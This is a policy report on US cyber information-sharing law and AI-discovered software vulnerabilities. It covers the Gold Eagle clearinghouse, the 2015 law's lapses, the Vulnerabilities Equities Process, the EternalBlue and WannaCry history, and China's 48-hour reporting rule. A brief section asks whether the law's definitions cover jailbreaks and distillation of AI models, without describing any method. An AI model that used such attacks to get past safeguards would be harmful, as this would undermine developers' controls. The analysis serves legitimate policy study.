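| Sector information-sharing and analysis centres | Companies in one industry | Warnings about attacks, advice from analysts | Depend largely on their members for money |
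| Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center | States, towns, public schools and utilities | The same, plus security services | Lost its federal funding in September 2025 |
| CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing | Agencies and companies that sign up | Machine-readable indicators | Legal protections due to expire December 11 |
| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Large technology, security and infrastructure companies | Joint plans and discussion of current threats | Relies on an agency that has lost about a third of its staff |
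| NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Defence contractors | Threat intelligence and free security services | Has a growing role in AI security |
| Treasury briefings | Banks and other financial firms | Warnings, some of them classified | The Treasury now also leads Gold Eagle |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, software makers, infrastructure operators | Flaws found with AI, and their patches | Taking reports since July |
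| Early-access framework | Developers of covered frontier models | Unreleased models and test results | In use, but unpublished |

The sector centres grew out of a 1998 presidential directive that asked industry and government to work together on threats to infrastructure. Financial firms set up theirs the next year. A bank that receives a new kind of fraudulent email sends it to the centre, whose analysts remove the bank's name, compare the email with other members' reports and warn the other members. Members are more willing to report an embarrassing incident to a body they run than to a government agency.

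States and towns have their own sharing centre, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The federal government paid for much of its work for about two decades. CISA cut part of the money in early 2025 and ended its funding agreement on September 30 of that year, the same day the 2015 law first expired. The centre then turned to paid membership, which a large state can easily afford but a town with a single water-plant operator may not think of buying.

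Automated Indicator Sharing is the closest thing to a central exchange. A participant signs an agreement and sets up a server connected to its security equipment. When CISA adds an indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, the server passes it on and the participant's firewall can block the address automatically. Most indicators come from government agencies, some from classified sources, but companies can contribute too. The exchange has struggled to keep contributors. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared fell by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022.

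The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative brings together staff from CISA, other agencies and large companies to discuss threats and plan joint responses. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so the idea of a common channel for such reports predates the order.

The NSA offers companies that work for the Pentagon intelligence about foreign hackers, a filter that blocks known malicious websites, and scans of their internet-facing systems. The Treasury briefs financial firms, and it used the relationships built through those briefings when it summoned bank chiefs in April 2026 to warn them about Mythos. Neither agency offers hospitals as much help.

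Most of these channels are used to share information about attacks, which is most useful when it reaches as many defenders as possible. Details of an unpatched flaw have to stay among a few people until there is a fix. If CISA sent them to every participant in its automated exchange, they would probably reach an attacker before the patch was ready. Gold Eagle therefore fills a gap, and it is closer to the older work of coordinating disclosure than to threat sharing. Once a patch is out, the existing channels become useful again for telling water companies which products to update and which addresses the attacks are coming from.

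Gold Eagle has added a clearinghouse without closing any of the older channels, so it risks becoming just one more channel to monitor. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had already questioned whether the government had the right mix of central and industry-specific sharing, and criticised the lack of any plan to assess whether some methods should be retired. CISA has since worked on the exchange's data quality and speed, and GAO reported in 2025 that CISA had agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to make the exchange easier for agencies to use.

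The public side of the system has also weakened. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, noted that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year and that NIST now adds detail to only some of the flaws in its national database. He blamed both on reduced staff and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

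### Which parts of the programme the law covers

#### Unpatched flaws

An unpatched flaw found by an AI model fits the law's definition of an indicator well, because the definition includes security vulnerabilities regardless of who or what found them. A working exploit also fits, as a method of exploiting a vulnerability. A patch is a defensive measure.

The law does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service points out. But the law's definition of an information system names industrial control systems and programmable logic controllers, so it covers a flaw in a water plant's pump controller. The Service goes too far when it says the law's definitions do not explicitly include the technology that connects computers to physical equipment.

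It is harder to tell whether a report reaches the government by the right route. VINCE is run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that sending a report through VINCE counts as sharing it with the federal government or satisfies the required process. As of late July, the administration had not explained what confidentiality rules would apply to reports.

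This doubt may matter less than it seems, at least for lawsuits. If the university does not count as part of the government, a company that reports to it is sharing with another private organisation, which the law also protects from lawsuits. A company that reports directly to the Treasury is more exposed to lawsuits, because its report would bypass Homeland Security's process. The president could fix this by designating the Treasury as a second official entry point. The law allows him to do so after notifying Congress, though he cannot designate the Pentagon or the NSA. Meanwhile, a cautious bank could report the flaw through CISA's own platform, or to its sector centre, which could pass it on.

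The Pentagon sponsors the institute, and K&L Gates notes that centres of this type must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors. A company that reports a flaw to a Treasury programme may not expect the military to be able to see it.

#### Scan results

A scan result is partly covered. A finding that a hospital's server runs software with a known flaw describes a vulnerability, but a full map of the hospital's network, including hundreds of unaffected machines, contains much more than anyone needs to describe that flaw. The hospital would have to cut the map down before sharing it or protect the rest by contract.

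The law also covers scanning. A company may monitor its own systems, and another organisation's systems with that organisation's written consent, and is protected from lawsuits over that monitoring. An attack on a working network to test its defences goes beyond monitoring, so the tester and the owner have to settle in their agreement who pays if something breaks.

The records exemption is particularly useful for public bodies. A town that receives a list of weaknesses in its water plant, for example, does not have to release it in response to a public records request.

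#### Test scores

A test score, such as "the model completed 12 of 12 runs", mostly falls outside the law because it describes what a model can do rather than a flaw in someone's system or an attack on it. If the model found a new flaw in real software during the test, the company could share that flaw under the law, but sharing the score would require separate terms.

Those terms would also have to define what the score means. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 20, 2026), based partly on a meeting of experts, found that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities. Without such criteria, two companies could legally exchange scores and still not know whose model was more dangerous.

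#### Early access to a model

Early access to unreleased models is the worst fit for existing sharing arrangements, because a model is a product and does not describe a threat. The definition of a defensive measure covers tools as they are applied to particular systems. A developer might argue that a model used to find flaws qualifies, but it would be a stretch to include handing over a general-purpose model that can also write exploits.

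The developer therefore needs a separate agreement on who may use the model and for what purpose, and on who owns what the testers learn. Federal records law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from disclosure, so the public could not obtain the model through a records request. But the exemption would not stop an agency from using the model in ways the developer disliked.

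#### Attacks on the models themselves

The law fits some attacks on AI models and not others. If a hacker steals a model's weights from a company's servers, the method is plainly an indicator. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts. It defeats a control, but the law is written for controls that protect a computer system or its data, and a model's refusals mostly protect other people's systems.

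Distillation is a similar case, since a rival can copy a model through its answers without breaking into anything, and the law does not count a mere breach of consumer terms of service as a threat. Daniel told Roll Call that there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new ones for things like distillation. This affects the early-warning system Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force, because companies will want to know whether a jailbreak report has the same protection as a report of a break-in.

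#### Joint work on scans and patches

The antitrust exemption supports Gold Eagle's plan to stop companies from repeating each other's scans. If two competing banks divided a list of open-source libraries between them, they could look as if they had agreed not to compete. The exemption lets companies help each other investigate and reduce threats, which should cover dividing the scans. It would not cover an agreement to buy security tools from only one supplier.

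The 2015 law's liability protection may have a bigger gap for damage caused by patches. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists deploying defensive measures among the activities the law protects from liability. But the section that bars lawsuits names only monitoring, sharing and receiving. Elsewhere the law authorises companies to use defensive measures on their own systems, which is a weaker protection. If a hospital installs a patch it received through Gold Eagle and the patch shuts down its pharmacy, the law may not stop a patient from suing over the failure. Wiley suggests that the clearinghouse's contract terms, or other administration policies, could protect participants where the law does not.

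#### People who find flaws

Independent researchers have less protection than companies. The 2015 law protects them when they share a flaw, but not when they break into someone's computer to find one. For break-ins, they rely on a Justice Department policy, revised in May 2022, that tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. K&L Gates explains that the policy does not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and that any administration can change it. The June order makes prosecuting AI-assisted break-ins a priority, so researchers who use a model to probe a company's systems without permission have good reason to be careful.

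### When a bank reports its own flaw

Two days after Gold Eagle launched, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting vulnerabilities to it could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*).

The 2015 law addresses much of this warning. Suppose a bank reports a flaw in a compression library and mentions that 40 of its servers still run the faulty version. If the report qualifies as an indicator and goes through an approved channel, customers cannot sue the bank for sending it, bank regulators cannot base an enforcement case on it, and journalists cannot get it through a records request.

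But the law protects only the report. If bank examiners visit three months later and find the 40 servers still unpatched, they can act on their own findings. If hackers get in first and steal customers' data, the customers can sue. The bank clearly knew about the flaw by the date of the report, and the customers' lawyers would try to show that it knew and did nothing, perhaps from internal emails or repair records.

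This is a reason to fix the servers quickly, but only a weak reason not to report the flaw. The bank knew about the flaw before it told Gold Eagle, and its own records would still exist if it had kept quiet. A report may even help the bank in court by showing that it took the problem seriously. The bank can reduce its risk further by leaving the list of its own servers out of the report, since other users of the library only need to know about the flaw in the library.

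K&L Gates recommends looking at a second form of protection, the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which keeps qualifying submissions from infrastructure operators out of public records and limits how regulators can use them. The programme rests on a 2002 law with no expiry date. The operator has to request the protection from CISA, which checks that the information qualifies, so the bank cannot assume that a report to the Treasury gets it automatically.

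### Lapses and short extensions

Congress wrote the 2015 law to last ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and stayed lapsed until November 12, when Congress extended it to the end of January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed it on February 3, until September 30. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending bill then moved the expiration date to December 11.

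The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This helped companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, though they could not have counted on it at the time. Information that companies share while the law is in force stays protected after it expires, but anything they share afterwards may not be.

The lapses seem to have done less damage than people feared. During the first one, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, predicted that other industries would share less and create "blind spots in our defenses", according to American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*. A year later Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining or existing participants from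 sharing more.

Companies that have exchanged warnings for years can get through a gap of a few weeks in the main legal protection because they already have agreements, habits and people they trust. Gold Eagle depends on companies starting to do something new, which their lawyers have to approve while that protection repeatedly comes within days of expiring.

Even so, the official's phrase "fundamentally challenged" somewhat overstates the problem. Without the law, the order would still be in force, and someone who found a flaw could still tell the software's maker. CERT/CC had been coordinating disclosures for 27 years before Congress passed the law. Its absence would most hurt the clearinghouse's most ambitious work, which is getting competitors to pool their findings and share them with the government in bulk.

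### The fight over renewal

Almost everyone involved wants a longer renewal, including the Trump administration. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants to attach an amendment that would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that it "would become illegal" to send the FBI to threaten Twitter or Facebook.

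Paul's complaint is mostly about CISA, the agency, and its past work on disinformation. The 2015 law has the same initials, and Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two and calls him "the impediment" to renewal. The law does not authorise officials to police social media, so Paul's amendment would address a different problem. He has held to it because other senators badly want the renewal bill to pass.

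Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the law for ten years, one of which would also rename it. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a ten-year renewal with some changes, but the full House has not voted on that bill. The House did include a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill it passed on July 22, but the Senate's version of the defence bill does not include one.

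Thirty-five industry groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and groups for aviation and telecommunications, asked the leaders negotiating the final defence bill on November 1 to keep the House's extension. They argued that AI had made the extension more urgent by "collapsing the window" between finding a weakness and attacking it. Defenders could keep up only if they shared information quickly, which depended on legal certainty, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The groups represent the companies that the law protects, so their support is no surprise. Their argument is sound, but it does not address the shortage of people to fix the flaws.

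GAO's November report offers support from a source with less at stake. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges, and better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the full report links companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools to uncertainty over liability, and notes that a law that predates generative AI makes AI-specific threats hard to report. It suggests long-term liability protection but doesn't mention that the existing protection was three weeks from expiring.

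*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a bipartisan spending bill on December 8, three days before the deadline. The bill would keep the government open until March 19 and extend the law again. The House had not yet voted on it, and senators were still negotiating a larger year-end package.

Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who co-sponsored Peters' original ten-year extension, is expected to replace Paul as the committee's chair. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the law as it stands, to give Congress time to write definitions that suit AI. That would be better for the programme than another ten years of the present text, which protects reports of flaws quite well but leaves companies unsure whether reports of jailbreaks are protected.

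## Whether the government discloses the flaws it finds

The NSA has two jobs that conflict whenever it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. It protects the government's most sensitive networks, which would be safer if the software's maker fixed the flaw. It also spies on foreign networks, and a flaw the maker doesn't know about is a good way in. If the NSA tells the maker, it usually loses that access, because the patch fixes the flaw for everyone.

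The programme will make this conflict more frequent because it offers the agency early use of models that find many flaws. DiMolfetta, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and was evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. In May, Representative Jim Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026).

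The same tools also give the agency a reason to disclose the flaws it finds. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA had confirmed that Mythos Preview found flaws in nearly all classified systems within hours during a controlled exercise. Officials clarified that Mythos Preview had found the flaws but not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. If those flaws are in commercial products, foreign spies can look for them too.

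### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files, is the standard example of the harm that keeping a flaw secret can cause. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without anyone clicking on anything. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017, and a month later the group published EternalBlue.

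On May 12, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the health service's hospitals and other care, and the service estimated that 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage. *Cyber Superstorms*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, treats the leak as a natural experiment in what happens when many people suddenly get working exploits.

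Slow patching was also to blame. Microsoft's patch had been out for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. The NSA's late warning probably prevented something worse, but a warning five years earlier would have given hospitals years instead of two months to install the fix.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The federal government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), named for the interests, or "equities," that different agencies have in the flaw. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the process to support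 its denial, as the journalist Zetter recounts in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told her that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA reviewed the flaws it knew about internally, without other agencies. If the NSA was using EternalBlue by 2012, it probably decided alone to keep the underlying flaw secret.

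The first Trump administration published the current charter in November 2017, after officials lost control of hacking tools that attackers then used around the world, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The National Security Council oversees the process. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, acts as secretariat and keeps the records, and most of the flaws under review are ones it found.

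An agency that finds a flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other members, who have five to respond. If they can't agree, the board votes. After a decision to disclose, the agency normally has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reviews it each year, or at once if someone else starts exploiting it. The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning a few organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

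The charter lists four groups of criteria. The first, on defence, covers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether a patch is practical. The others cover the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations; the risk to American companies if it came out that the government knew about the flaw; and the risk to relations with other countries. The board is supposed to favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Rob Joyce, who issued the charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017).

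These criteria are hard to apply. Katie Moussouris, who used to work at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws because it doesn't know which medical devices or banking machines contain its code. An NSA analyst can put a much clearer value on a flaw that gives access to a particular foreign ministry.

Agencies don't have to submit flaws to the board if they bought them under a nondisclosure agreement or received them from a foreign government under certain terms, though they must tell the board how many there are. The charter's definition of a vulnerability also leaves out poor configuration and devices designed without security features. That would exclude many of the old industrial controllers that water and power companies depend on.

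The 2017 charter is still the latest public version. According to the text on congress.wiki, Congress has since required ODNI to give the intelligence committees annual figures and to report changes to the process. The process itself is only policy, so the president can change it. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the presumption so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless there is a reason to disclose it.

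### How many flaws the government keeps

The only official annual count that Zetter found is one page long. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023. The board had earlier decided to keep ten of these secret. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had been patched because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information, although the law requires the figure.

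The page does not give the number of flaws the board kept. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. If that rate held in 2023, when 29 flaws were disclosed on first review, the board kept about three, but the page would look the same if the board had kept 300. The percentage also does not show how soon flaws are disclosed. When the NSA gave a figure of more than 91 percent in 2015, a former White House official thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had used many of those flaws for spying before disclosing them, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

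Healey estimated in 2016 that the NSA's stockpile held only dozens of flaws (Fortune, 2016). It might now grow beyond that even if the government disclosed 90 percent of the flaws it considered. AI models found a few flaws at a time through most of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 and Mythos found thousands, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. If agencies submitted 3,000 flaws a year, the board would have to consider about 12 every working day, and it would still keep 300 a year after disclosing 90 percent. A process built for dozens of decisions a year would need either many more staff or a rule for deciding most cases without a vote.

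### Flaws found under the programme

In their May letter, House members asked whether the VEP needed to be adapted for a large number of flaws found by AI. Trump signed the order three weeks later, and its text on the White House website does not mention the VEP. The VEP charter therefore still applies, and it covers new, non-public flaws whatever tool found them. If the NSA uses a covered frontier model to find such a flaw in a commercial product and wants to keep it secret, the agency should take it to the board.

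The exception for nondisclosure agreements could weaken that duty. The order allows "nondisclosure requirements" on the government's early access, and the framework that contains the details is secret. If the requirements cover the flaws a model finds, and not just the model itself, an agency might argue that it could not submit those flaws for review. A developer could prevent this by requiring the government to tell other companies about flaws found in their software.

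A flaw that a company reports to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse probably doesn't need a review. The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers or incident response, if the agency intends to disclose them quickly. The order has the clearinghouse coordinate repairs, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described its platform as a way to get flaws patched, so its purpose is disclosure. A week-long board review of each report would only delay the patch.

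Neither the order nor officials' public statements settle whether the NSA may use a reported flaw while the software's makers are still writing the patch. The agency helped form the clearinghouse, but what access it has to the reports is not public. The 2015 information-sharing law limits what agencies may do with flaws that companies share under it, and general foreign spying is not a permitted use. CERT/CC, which handles the cases that Gold Eagle passes to VINCE, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if there is no patch. Reports that Gold Eagle does not pass on have no public deadline. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has promised that people will check that the agency's use of AI is legal, but he was talking about surveillance rules.

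The Treasury could remove most of this doubt by publishing a promise that no agency will spy using flaws it learned of through Gold Eagle. The NSA would lose little, since it can search for flaws itself, and companies would have one less reason not to report.

### Whether rivals will find the same flaws

Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017 RAND, a research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day flaws and found that they stayed secret for about seven years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them. At that rate, 84 percent of a stockpile would still be secret after three years. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent a year, only 12.5 percent would be.

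Nobody has measured the new rate, but there are signs that it is rising. According to Aspen Digital, a researcher has already used Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, to find new flaws. Google had confirmed only one AI-developed zero-day exploit, in the criminal case it announced in May, but in testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) it inferred that states were developing them too. Joyce, who once defended the charter, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that every repository of code had become "a liability with a clock on it". *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming flood of flaws requires the government to change how it decides which ones to keep.

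Private laboratories may also know about a flaw before the NSA does. On December 4, 2026, McLaughlin and Martin reported in *NSA says AI labs have discovered vulnerabilities in encryption tools* that the agency had spoken publicly about a potential threat to the mathematics behind internet security. Because the laboratories had made the discovery, the NSA could not have kept it secret for long.

The best argument for keeping flaws secret is that AI models differ in how many they find. In Firefox, for example, Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws as Claude Opus 4.6. A rival with a model a few months behind may miss most of what the NSA finds with the newest one. AI also makes a kept flaw easier to replace, so the NSA could use one for a few months, disclose it and find another. And some flaws are in software that hardly anyone outside a hostile country uses, so a patch would mainly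 protect that country's government.

These points justify keeping some flaws secret for months, but not keeping a flaw in widely used American software secret for five years, as the NSA reportedly did with EternalBlue. Under the order, other trusted partners may get a model about 30 days after the government does, and they can then find the same flaws, so the board's yearly review is too slow. It would make more sense to reconsider every flaw found with a model when the developer releases that model more widely.

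Most software may have so many flaws that patching one barely slows an attacker. The evidence is mixed. Mythos found thousands of flaws across major products, but only one minor flaw in the heavily audited curl. Disclosure seems most worthwhile for software in which people can eventually fix most of the flaws.

### The store as a target

Gold Eagle collects flaws that nobody has patched yet, so its records would be very useful to an attacker. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris asked why anyone would "hack [more than a thousand] open-source projects" when one break-in would be enough. At the July launch, an official said the administration was building a way to share the flaws without leaks. SC Media reported that the administration had not specified how it would protect the data, and no detailed public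 explanation seems to have followed.

In late November an intruder got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that tracks money laundering, and the bureau took some of them offline. At a House hearing on December 1, Representative Maxine Waters cited the breach as a reason to doubt that the administration's financial regulators took cyber threats seriously, as Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The breach shows that attackers can get into the department that houses the clearinghouse, but it reveals little about the clearinghouse's own security, because there is no public sign that the intruder reached Gold Eagle, and VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon University.

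Moving the store to another agency might not make it safer. The CIA and FBI also suffered recent breaches, according to Bracken, and Luta Security, Moussouris's firm, notes that keys to CISA's cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. Suppliers add to the risk. The House members pointed out in their letter that unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos through a third-party vendor in April.

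Luta Security recommends strict access controls, checks on every request, even from inside the network, and planning for a breach. For a store of flaws, this could mean letting each engineer open only assigned cases and keeping working exploits separate from descriptions of the flaws. Staff could also plant a few fake reports, so that an attempt to use one would reveal a leak.

Keeping fewer flaws in the store would also help. Its size equals the number of flaws arriving each week multiplied by the weeks each one stays, so if 420 real flaws arrive a week and each stays 90 days, the store holds 5,400. Halving the time would halve the store, but only faster patching makes users safer, because publishing a flaw without a fix exposes it to everyone.

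A plan for a breach should include whom to warn first. After the Shadow Brokers theft, the NSA had to warn Microsoft in time for it to write a patch. If a thief copied Gold Eagle's records, officials could have to report thousands of flaws to hundreds of maintainers at once. They would need an up-to-date ranking of the flaws, and workarounds for the most dangerous ones, before the theft happened.

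### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make or supply network products to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, usually before a patch exists. The rule also bars people from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The government can punish companies that report late. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, after the company reported the Log4j flaw to the software's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

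Research published by the Atlantic Council in 2023 found that the ministry passes reports to organisations that include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. China has no published counterpart to the VEP. The American system leaves companies free not to report, and on paper an agency needs the board's approval to keep a flaw secret. These differences are significant, but Americans cannot check most of the board's work.

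The Chinese rule could also affect flaws that Gold Eagle handles. Many American technology companies sell products in China. If CERT/CC tells one of them about a flaw, the company may have to report it to the Chinese government within two days, weeks before a patch is ready. Keeping the case private in VINCE would not prevent this, because the duty to report begins when the company learns of the flaw. Sending the company a tested patch with the report would at least shorten the time Chinese spies have to exploit the flaw.
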